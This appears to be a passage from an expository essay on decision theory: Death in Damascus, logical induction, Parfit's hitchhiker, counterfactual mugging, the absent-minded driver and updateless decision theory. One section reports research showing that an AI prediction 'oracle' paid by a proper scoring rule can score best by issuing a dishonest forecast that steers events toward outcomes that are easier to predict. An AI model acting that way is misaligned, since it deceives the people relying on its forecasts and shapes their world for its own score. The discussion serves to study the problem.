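Two further objections concern Garrabrant's use of "past" and "future". The critic observed that our beliefs don't affect most of the future, such as when the Sun will expand and engulf the Earth. In Garrabrant's sense, that event is space-like separated from us rather than in our future. The critic also observed that detectives and historians need probabilities for the past. Garrabrant proposes splitting a partly observed fact into the part the agent observed, which is in its past, and the rest, which is space-like separated. He conceded that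 this split is not always clean. If someone chooses a coin's bias at random and the agent sees some of the flips, the bias is in the agent's past because the flips depend on it, but the agent does not know the bias. This weakens Garrabrant's classification but not his argument about *S*.

### Death in Damascus

Self-undermining beliefs also make some decisions unstable. In Death in Damascus, a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where he will be and will wait for him there. Suppose that the prediction is right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0.

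Let *p* be the probability the man gives to going to Aleppo. The probability that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. A CDT agent treats Death's location as something its act cannot change, so it values the two acts as follows:

$$V(\text{Aleppo}) = 0.9 - 0.8p \qquad\quad V(\text{Damascus}) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

If the man is sure he will stay in Damascus, *p* is 0, and fleeing to Aleppo looks better by 0.9 to 0.1. If he is sure he will flee, *p* is 1, and staying looks better by the same margin. Leaning toward either act makes the other look better. The two are equal only at *p* = 0.5, where each has a value of 0.5.

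An EDT agent avoids this problem because its chance of survival is 0.1 whether it stays or flees. It is therefore indifferent between the two if the journey is free, and it stays if the journey costs anything. Yudkowsky and Soares think that staying is obviously right when Death's prediction is reliable and fleeing costs $1,000. They object that a CDT agent who expects to stay reasons as if Death could predict all of its behaviour except this final decision. Such an agent assigns a 0.9 chance to surviving if it flees, which is misleading because only one in ten of those who flee survives.

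### Deliberation as a process

The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent starts with some probability of performing each act, works out the expected utilities and becomes more inclined towards the better act. Its new inclination is evidence about the world, so it works out the utilities again. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes this as an equation in which the agent's inclination changes at a rate proportional to the difference in expected utility. For the 90% accurate Death, with a constant *k* for the speed of deliberation, it becomes:

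$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,[V(\text{Aleppo}) - V(\text{Damascus})] = k\,(0.8 - 1.6p)$$

If the man starts at *p* = 0.1, Aleppo is worth 0.82 and Damascus 0.18, so *p* rises. If he starts above 0.5, *p* falls. Either way, it settles at 0.5. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better to a CDT agent, so the same process ends with the agent certain that it will take both.

A cost of fleeing moves the balance. In Khan's version survival is worth 10, fleeing costs 1 and Death is 99% accurate. The two acts are equally good when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45, which requires the agent to give about 0.449 to fleeing. (Khan gives 0.474, which would fit a cost of one half.)

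Eells argued that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires has no reason to treat its act as further evidence. Simon Huttegger combined this argument with Skyrms's process, so that an EDT agent comes to see its act and the state of the world as independent while it deliberates. Khan shows that this agent always ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In Death in Damascus, however, the outcome depends on how the correlation between act and state fades during deliberation, so the combination does not reliably make EDT agree with CDT.

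At *p* = 0.5 the man has to go somewhere, and causal decision theorists disagree about what this state means. In Skyrms's model he is simply undecided, and something other than deliberation has to break the tie. Frank Arntzenius counts the balanced state as a "mixed decision". Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases this proposal relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, holds that an agent should act only on beliefs that use all the freely available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause, including the evidence from its own deliberation. On his view, once the agent has used this evidence, the two acts are equally good and it may choose either, even if it knows it will regret the choice. Armendt (2019), in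 *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, also finds instability fascinating but doesn't consider it a problem for causal decision theory.

These views explain how a CDT agent can stop deliberating, but the agent may stop with a false belief about its chances of survival. The article *Death in Damascus* adds a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if the agent survives. The agent chooses a city and decides whether to buy the ticket at the same time. At *p* = 0.5 it gives itself an even chance of survival, so it values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. Once it has chosen a city, it realises that a highly reliable Death will be there, so it would sell the ticket back for a cent, at a foreseeable loss of 99 cents.

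This objection assumes that Death can predict how the agent breaks the tie. If Death can predict only that the agent will be undecided, the even chance is accurate and the ticket is worth buying. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) criticise CDT and attempts to extend it to such cases. They propose that an agent should instead ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. An agent who reasons this way sees that Death's prediction would match whatever it chose, so it stays and saves the cost of the journey.

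### Paying for a coin toss

The philosopher Arif Ahmed based an objection to CDT on what Death can predict. Suppose the man can pay a small fee to let a coin decide where he goes, and Death cannot predict how it lands. Tossing the coin gives him an even chance of survival, compared with one in ten if he chooses a city himself. With a fee of 0.05, an EDT agent values the toss at 0.45 and each city at 0.1, so it pays the fee.

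A CDT agent never pays for the coin toss, whatever it believes about Death's location. If it thinks that Death is in Aleppo with probability *d*, it gives itself a chance *d* of surviving in Damascus and 1 − *d* in Aleppo. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the agent always values one of the cities above the toss, which is worth 0.45. Deliberation doesn't help, because even an undecided agent values each city at 0.5.

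Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, a blog post on Ahmed's case, replies that this comparison depends on whether Death can also predict how an undecided agent breaks the tie. Harper once said that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". If Death cannot predict this device either, the CDT agent has a free coin of its own. Schwarz compares the average results in four cases. They are as follows if Death is perfectly accurate about whatever Death can predict:

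| What Death can predict | CDT agent that remains undecided | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 0.5 | 0.5 minus the fee, by tossing |
| Only the coin | 0.5 | 0, by choosing a city |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 0.5 minus the fee, by tossing |
| Both | 0 | 0, by choosing a city |

Ahmed's objection depends on the third case, but Schwarz argues that a CDT agent in that case has no stable state and so would not settle on being undecided. Being undecided means certain death, so any definite plan looks better. Choosing a city is unstable for the usual reason. Tossing the coin is also unstable, because an agent who is sure it will toss thinks it could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and save the fee.

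He finds this awkward but defensible. If the fee for tossing were the loss of both arms, an agent sure of tossing would see a clear advantage in going straight to Aleppo. The preference for tossing may come from assuming that one of the options must be rational. He also suggests ranking the unstable states by expected utility, which would make a decision to toss the best of them.

The defence is unsatisfactory for anyone who wants decision theory to guide an agent's choices. Schwarz himself makes this complaint about a case in which Death is only 60% accurate, but Death's sister immediately kills anyone who remains undecided. The agent should surely pick a city, yet neither choice is stable. Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and those instructions are incomplete if they don't cover cases where no choice is stable. Ahmed's case therefore reveals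 a gap in CDT, even if it doesn't show that paying for the coin is the only rational choice.

### When a belief can settle

A belief is a fixed point if it is correct given its own effect on the world. Let *f*(*p*) be the probability that an event happens if the agent forecasts it with probability *p*. The forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*.

A fixed point always exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the probability. For a single event, the graph of *f* is on or above the diagonal line *f*(*p*) = *p* at *p* = 0 and on or below it at *p* = 1, so a curve without jumps must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to forecasts with any finite number of outcomes. Garrabrant's sentence has no fixed point because its *f* is 1 for every *p* below 1/2 and 0 for every other *p*, so it jumps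 across the diagonal.

Existence does not guarantee that there is only one. Banach's fixed point theorem gives a condition that does: any change in the forecast must change the true probabilities by less than a fixed fraction of that change, where the fraction is below 1. When people react more strongly, there may be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, and the probability of a run is

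$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are fixed points. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would be accurate, but the bank and its customers would much prefer 10%.

The fixed point that the newspaper reaches can depend on its first forecast. Suppose it repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability of failure that the last forecast produced. From 0.5 it moves to 0.476 and then down towards 0.1, while from 0.7 it moves to 0.718 and then up towards 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable, since the forecast moves away from it after any small error. A forecaster that cares only about accuracy has no reason to leave 0.9, and it can't learn from its record that a forecast of 0.1 would also have been accurate and would probably have saved the bank.

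### Why good scoring does not ensure honest forecasts

Institutions that want honest forecasts often pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives a score that depends on the forecast and the outcome, and a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting its real beliefs. One example is the quadratic rule. If the forecast gives an event probability *p* and the forecaster believes its true probability is *q*, the expected score is

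$$S(p,q) = 2\,[pq + (1-p)(1-q)] - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

For a fixed *q*, this is largest at *p* = *q*. The guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. It fails for a prediction market on whether its own last bet will be under 50%, because a trader's bet may determine the answer.

Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasts that affect the event they predict, so that the event's probability *q* is a function *f*(*p*) of the forecast *p*. Their work is motivated by the proposal to make AI safer by building "oracles" that only make predictions. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast matches the probability it produces (a fixed point, *f*(*p*) = *p*), but a different forecast scores better.

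For example, suppose the true probability is *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.2(*p* − 0.3), so the forecast has a modest influence and the only fixed point is 0.3. Under the quadratic rule, forecasting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.58. Forecasting about 0.233 gives about 0.585, even though the true probability is then about 0.287. The low forecast is slightly inaccurate, but it scores higher because it makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict. The incentive to forecast inaccurately is much stronger in the bank example. The 10% and 90% forecasts each give 0.82, while announcing that a run is certain gives 0.892 because it raises the probability of a run to 94.6%.

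This kind of distortion is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if nature draws *f* at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, then with probability 1 the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 random linear functions. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point. These are toy models, so the figures don't show how large the problem would be in practice.

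If there are only two outcomes and the influence of the forecast is bounded, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But the stakes must then vary enormously. For example, a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the influence of the forecast.

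Changing how the forecaster optimises works better than changing the rule. If the forecaster treats the current probabilities as given, finds the best forecast for them and repeats the process after they change, it can stop only at a fixed point. It then has no incentive to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Its forecasts are honest, but its starting point may determine which fixed point it reaches, as in the bank example.

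### How a logical inductor treats a sentence about itself

Logical induction is a method of improving probabilities for mathematical statements over time, including statements about the reasoner's own probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A slow process proves theorems while traders try to profit from prices that ignore some pattern. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

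Each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader may buy fewer and fewer shares as the price approaches 50 cents, but cannot buy a hundred at every price below 50 cents and none at 50. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there are prices at which the traders' combined orders cannot make a profit, and the algorithm searches for prices close enough to these.

Consider a series of sentences, one for each day *n*, each equivalent to the statement that its own price on day *n* is below some number *p*:

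$$\chi_n \leftrightarrow \big(\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < p\big)$$

With *p* = 0.5, these are versions of Garrabrant's sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the day's sentence converges to *p* as the days go on. Suppose *p* is 0.8. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true, so traders would buy and push the price up. They would sell if it were clearly above 80 cents, because the sentence would then be false. The price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will end up above or below. To the traders, it looks 80% likely to end up below, which makes 80 cents a fair price.

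The paper compares this to a case in which a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." The claim is false if you are confident at that time that it is true, and true if you are confident that it is false. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability moves so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show it below 80%.

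The inductor escapes the contradiction that *S* creates for an exact reasoner because it knows its own probabilities only approximately. The paper proves that the inductor learns whether its probability for a sentence lies in a given range, unless that probability is within a small margin of the range's edge. This margin shrinks over time. The contradiction requires the agent to know which side of 1/2 its probability falls on, and the inductor remains uncertain of this near 1/2. Reflective oracles, imaginary devices that tell agents whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above or below some boundary, instead answer at random when the probability falls exactly on the boundary.

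Garrabrant suggested in 2018 that the ability to reason about such sentences may be why logical inductors do not seem entirely Bayesian. Their success with these sentences is limited, however, because the theorem concerns a long series of sentences and guarantees nothing about any one day. An inductor would still satisfy the definition if all its probabilities on day 23 were replaced with nonsense. A price near 0.5 also does not make the inductor accurate about any single version of Garrabrant's sentence, since each version is either true or false.

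The theorem also covers only sentences that undermine themselves. If a sentence instead states that its own price is above 0.5, a price near 0 and a price near 1 would both be self-confirming. The rule against unlimited profits doesn't favor either price, even if one would lead to a much better outcome.

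## Plans that a later self has reason to abandon

An agent can have settled beliefs and still disagree with its own earlier plans. Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it picks the best plan it can find, events unfold in a way the plan allowed for, and it then prefers to do something else when the time comes to act. One example is the CDT agent that, a week before the forecast, hopes to be a one-boxer but later takes both boxes.

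### Where the disagreement comes from

The most familiar reason for abandoning a plan is a change in tastes. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied people who value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, and showed that most ways of discounting the future lead them to overturn their own plans. Suppose a woman values *x* dollars received in *d* days at *x*/(1 + *d*), a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. If she is offered $50 in 10 days or $80 in 11, the $50 is worth about 4.55 to her (50/11) and the $80 about 6.67 (80/12), so she plans to wait for the $80. Ten days later, $50 now is worth 50 to her and $80 tomorrow is worth 40, so she takes the $50. Exponential discounting, which multiplies the value by the same fraction for every day of delay, removes the conflict because the ratio between the values of the two rewards stays the same as they get closer.

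New information does not usually cause dynamic inconsistency. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if the sky is grey, and to leave it at home otherwise, doesn't abandon her plan by looking out of the window. A plan that assigns an act to every possible observation is a policy. If *π* is a policy and *π*(*o*) is the act it assigns to observation *o*, then ordinarily

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_o P(o)\; E[U \mid o, \pi(o)]$$

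Each act appears in only one term of the sum, so the agent can wait for its observation, choose the best act for the corresponding term, and still do what the best policy required.

A predictor can break this separation. If it responds to what the agent *would* do, the agent's payoff after one observation may depend on the act it would have chosen after another. An agent that considers only the term for its actual observation then ignores some of its policy's effects. Garrabrant later built a similar separation into a formal definition of observation. Counterfactual mugging, one of the cases below, violates that definition. Poor memory can also break the separation, even without a predictor.

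### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The woman with the $80 plan is naive if she never asks whether she will carry it out. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she will take the $50 and treats this as a fact about the world, like the weather. She may then pay to restrict her later self. By her present values, $80 in 11 days is worth about $2.12 more than $50 in 10 days, so she would pay up to that much today to have someone lock the $50 away.

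The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. A resolute agent carries out the plan because she settled on it, so she needs no lock. By the standards of the self that made the plan, this does at least as well as sophistication and saves the fee. But it is hard to explain why the later self should go along with the plan. If her tastes have changed, sticking to it means acting on wishes she no longer has. This difficulty is smaller in the cases below, where the agent wants the same things throughout.

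Causal decision theorists may also have their own reason to care about plans. They defend two-boxing by the principle that nobody should choose an act she knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses Ahmed's argument that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of choices. Causal decision theory appears to violate the principle for sequences.

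### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who cares only about money will take him to town if he will pay her once they arrive, and she is good at judging whether he will. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version the fare is $1,000, dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver is right 99% of the time.

Once the hitchhiker is in town, nothing he does can put him back in the desert, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT does too, because he already knows that he survived, and refusing to pay is no longer evidence that he will die there. But the driver leaves behind nearly everyone who reasons this way. The expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for a hitchhiker who would pay, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one who would refuse.

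The hitchhiker stranded in the desert would sign an enforceable contract to pay the driver for a ride to town, but nobody is there to enforce one. If he is sophisticated, he knows he will not pay once in town, so he cannot honestly promise to. If he is naive, he promises sincerely and then changes his mind. A driver who can only detect lies will give him a free ride, but one who can predict what he will do will leave him to die. If he is resolute, he promises and pays. In logical time, his choice in town comes before the driver's decision because her decision depends on it.

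### Counterfactual mugging

A hitchhiker who pays has at least received the ride. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent pays and receives nothing. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the $100.

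Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \$10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times \$100 = \$4{,}950$$

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply loses $100. CDT refuses because the payment causes nothing good. EDT refuses too, because the agent already knows that the coin landed tails and paying brings no good news. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for AI safety research, points out that agents following either rule would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them beforehand.

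The case would be easier if Omega came back every week. Even a CDT agent might then pay to improve its chance of $10,000 next time, as LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. Nesov rules out this motive by stipulating that the agent's answer will change nothing else in reality.

### A card game with the same structure

Demski and Garrabrant give a more ordinary version of the problem. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high. A proper scoring rule gives him a reason to be honest. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is. They play only once. Bob cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

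Suppose Alice's card is low. If she shows it, Bob states a probability of 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, a hidden card must be high, so Bob would state a probability of 1 whenever she hid one. She would then lose nothing half the time and $1 the other half, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and states 1/2, so she always loses 25 cents.

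When Alice hides her low card, she gives up 25 cents in the game she is playing to save 75 cents in a game where she holds a high card. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Keeping secrets often involves such a sacrifice. If a politician says "no comment" only when she has something to hide, then saying it reveals that she is hiding something.

### The absent-minded driver

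Dynamic inconsistency can also appear without a predictor or an opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. He needs to take the second exit from the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that readers who find such forgetting far-fetched imagine he needs the 17th exit instead. The driver could also represent an organisation that has to give one simple instruction to several people who act at different times.

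If the driver cannot randomise, he must either leave at every exit, which is worth 0, or continue at every exit, which is worth 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that a driver with this plan is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, an average of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he now wants to leave. But if he reasons this way at every exit, he would have left at the first one. He must therefore be at the first exit now, and should continue. He knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences have not changed.

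Randomising helps him but does not remove the conflict. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$p^2 + 4p(1-p)$$

This is 1.25 if he tosses a fair coin. Its maximum is 4/3, at *p* = 2/3. Over many trips with that plan, he reaches the second exit two times for every three times he reaches the first, so at any exit he should give probability 0.6 to being at the first. Suppose he now reconsiders what *p* to use for this exit and any later one. The expected payoff is

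$$0.6\,[p^2 + 4p(1-p)] + 0.4\,[p + 4(1-p)]$$

This is 1.6 at *p* = 2/3 but 1.8 at *p* = 1/3, so he wants to continue only a third of the time. A driver who did this on every trip would average 1 instead of 4/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He cannot also decide what happens at the other exit, although he knows that he will reason in the same way when he is there. Let *q* be the probability of continuing at the other exit. He is then at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + *q*), and his two acts have the values

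$$V(\text{exit}) = \frac{4q}{1+q} \qquad\quad V(\text{continue}) = \frac{4 - 2q}{1+q}$$

At *q* = 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so a driver who expects to follow the plan at the other exit has no reason to depart from it at this one.

Piccione and Rubinstein, replying to this and other comments in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), accept that the assumption is plausible but not that it is the only reasonable one. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will face identical circumstances at the next exit. If the change carries over and his beliefs must fit the rule he follows, the only stable probability of continuing is 4/9. They also think the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot randomise. In that case, Aumann and colleagues' approach gives no stable answer, because the driver wants to leave at this exit if he expects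 to continue at the other, and to continue here if he expects to leave there.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa argues for describing the problem so that no such exit appears twice on one route. The driver becomes two agents who are equally likely to act first, and each treats the other's behaviour as fixed. Continuing with probability 2/3 is the only equilibrium in which both behave alike. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the game also has an equilibrium, with an expected value of 2, where one agent always leaves and the other always continues. The driver cannot achieve this because he cannot tell which of the two agents he is.

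In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai published a blog post called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the same title as Aumann and colleagues' paper. Readers tried adjusting the driver's beliefs about which exit he is at to fit whatever *p* he considers. His expected payoff at an exit then becomes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. One reader explained that this formula counts twice any trip that reaches both exits, although the trip pays only once. The formula is correct for settling bets offered separately at each exit, but the driver should not choose *p* by maximising it.

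| How the driver chooses at an exit | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan, or reconsiders only the present act | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Maximises the average payoff over exits reached | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Reconsiders this exit and any later one until the rule is stable | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Some philosophers still defend 0.53, arguing that a driver with any other rule would accept a series of bets certain to lose money. But the driver in the story receives one payoff per trip, and by that measure the plan he made in the bar is best.

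### Updateless decision theory

Dai's own solution to the driver's problem was to remember the plan, or work it out again, and carry it out. He had proposed the general rule behind this a month earlier, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The paper describes an AI with source code *S* and an input *X* that contains all its memories and sensory data. The world is a program that runs *S* at one or more points, and the AI may not know which program the world is. For each output *S* could return on *X*, the AI works out how the possible programs would run, then returns the output with the best expected result. It does not first discard the worlds in which it would have received a different input.

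This rule became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, which can fail when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each wins a prize if they name different letters. The best letter for one copy depends on the other's choice, so an agent that considers one input at a time may name A in both cases. In 2010 Dai changed the rule so that the agent chooses a whole policy, such as "A on input 1 and B on input 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy *f* as

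$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\; U(E)$$

Here *E* is a way the world might go, *U*(*E*) is its utility, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent follows policy *f*. The agent finds the best policy, *f*\*, without using its input. When it receives *X*, it returns *f*\*(*X*).

A UDT agent pays the driver who rescued it from the desert, gives Omega the $100 and hides Alice's low card. In the absent-minded driver problem, it continues past each exit with probability 2/3. Dai conceded in the discussion of his post on that problem that this solution is unsatisfying as an account of belief, because it never uses the probability of being at the first exit.

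Despite its name, updateless decision theory (UDT) lets an agent respond to evidence, because a policy can depend on observations. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent predicts the colour of each ball before someone draws it, and a logarithmic rule scores the predictions. The best policy gives red a probability equal to the share of remaining balls that are red, so if the first ball is red, the next prediction is 4/9. A Bayesian who updates on each draw makes the same predictions. UDT differs from updating only when the agent's choice after one observation affects what happens after another.

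Some of these cases are unattractive. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes Alice threatening to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals a small amount. Carrying out a threat that leaves one worse off is irrational in standard game theory, which uses CDT. Under UDT, Alice should carry it out if a policy of doing so would have deterred enough theft to be worth the loss.

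Schwarz describes the conventional view of such cases in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If Donald would respond to blackmail by exposing the blackmailer, even though this would harm him more than paying, nobody who knew this would blackmail him. On the conventional view, Donald would be better off if people knew he was irrational, but exposing the blackmailer would still be irrational. The two sides therefore agree about which dispositions are beneficial but disagree about whether a beneficial disposition makes the acts that come from it rational.

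### The argument for paying Omega

Applied to counterfactual mugging, the case for UDT runs as follows:

1. Before the toss, the policy of paying has a higher expected utility than the policy of refusing.
2. If the agent could bind itself to the better policy at that time for free, it would be rational to do so.
3. After the toss, the agent has the same values as before, and it has learned nothing that the policy did not already provide for.
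4. If it was rational for an agent to bind itself to a policy, and premise 3 holds, it is rational to carry out the policy even when nothing binds the agent.
5. It is therefore rational to pay.

The first premise is arithmetic. The second holds under CDT if the agent binds itself before Omega makes its prediction. An opponent has to reject the fourth. The agent now knows that the coin landed tails, so the world in which it receives $10,000 does not exist. Binding itself earlier would have raised its chance of getting the money, but paying now has no such effect. Similarly, a homeowner who bought fire insurance shouldn't regret the premium after a year without fires, but one who never bought any has no reason to pay an insurer at the end of that year.

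One reply is that the agent should care about both branches. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that the agent can act as if there were no fact about which of its possible situations it is in. On this view, the choice affects a heads-world and a tails-world of equal weight, and Omega's arrival changes neither weight. This makes the agent's behaviour consistent, but it will not persuade someone who cares only about the worlds she might still be in. Her preferences are coherent, and calling them a mistake assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

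A symmetrical version of the problem provides a better reply. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing. The payer now does better in the actual world, not just in a world that turned out to be unreal.

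A critic can still accept this version and reject the original. The requests after heads and after tails are so alike that the agent can take its own payment as evidence that it would have paid in the other case. An EDT agent could therefore pay after seeing the coin without being updateless. If Omega asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails, payment is weaker evidence, because an agent might pay one sum and refuse the other.

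The argument gives an agent that can choose its own design in advance a strong reason to become one that pays. It does not show that refusing is irrational for an agent that never made such a choice. UDT requires more here than McClennen's resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan it actually made. Omega is more likely to surprise someone who never considered the matter, and under UDT that person should still carry out the plan an earlier self would have made.

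### Which earlier self should decide

Demski and Garrabrant argue that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An ideal Bayesian can do this because its initial probabilities cover them all. But an embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all the decisions.

The choice of standpoint can change the answer. Suppose a rival of Omega gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega's request, and the agent at first expects to meet one of the two, with probability *r* that it is the rival. A policy of paying is then worth 4,950(1 − *r*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*r* dollars, so refusing is better if *r* is above about 0.33. When Omega appears, the agent knows that it has not met the rival. UDT still makes the decision depend on *r*, even though an earlier self that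 had never thought of either being would have had no value for *r*.

Logical facts cause a deeper problem. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd and pays $10,000 if it is even. The digit is odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit may give each answer probability 1/2, and so value the policy of paying at $4,950, as it would with a coin. But an ideal Bayesian is certain of every logical truth, so it never thought the digit might be even. It refuses to pay because it never expected to gain from that policy.

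To treat the digit like the coin, an agent has to choose from a standpoint that lacks some mathematical knowledge. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical updatelessness and list it as an open problem. It is hard to say how much knowledge the standpoint should lack, because finding the best policy takes calculation. A self that has calculated very little will choose badly, but one that has calculated a lot may already know the digit. Dai's original proposal assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that gives the agent probabilities for such facts, and left open how it would work. The probabilities a logical inductor assigns on some early day could serve as the standpoint, but nothing guarantees that they are sensible on any particular day.

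### Later doubts

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. It had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, including Newcomb's problem, cooperation between twins and counterfactual mugging. He now thought its main achievement might be showing that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised.

One of his doubts concerns selfish preferences. UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, so it can represent a wish for a certain person to be rich, but not a wish that *I* be rich, whoever I turn out to be. Suppose a machine is about to copy someone. Beforehand, she wants the copies to share her money, but afterwards each copy may want all of it. UDT avoids this conflict by leaving selfish wishes out of the utility function, but people seem to have them.

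Another doubt is that UDT agents can earn less than CDT agents in a mixed population. Suppose 99% of agents follow UDT and 1% follow CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once with the payoffs from the twin case. The UDT agents cooperate because nearly all their partners reason as they do, and they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The CDT agents defect and average 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000.

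Defenders of UDT reply that anyone can profit from being mistaken for a cooperator. The UDT agents also have no better option, since they would get only $1,000 each if they all defected. Dai answered that the advantage does not work in reverse, because a few UDT agents in a population of mostly CDT agents would do no better than the rest. A CDT agent in the mixed population therefore has no obvious reason to switch to UDT, which is awkward for the claim that UDT improves on CDT.

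Dai also worried about races to commit. In a negotiation, an agent can gain by committing to a tough demand before its opponent does, if the opponent will notice and give way. A UDT agent can act as if it had committed before learning anything about its opponent, and the opponent can do the same. Each then has a reason to choose its policy from an earlier standpoint than the other's, where it knows less, and if both try this, they may make incompatible demands.

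## Trusting the reasoning of a later self

An agent that settles its whole policy early doesn't use anything it works out later. It often does better to leave some decisions open, because its later self will have seen more and thought for longer. But then it has to trust conclusions it cannot yet reach. Demski and Garrabrant point out the odd division of power in such a handover, where the earlier agent decides what its successor will be like but the successor is more intelligent.

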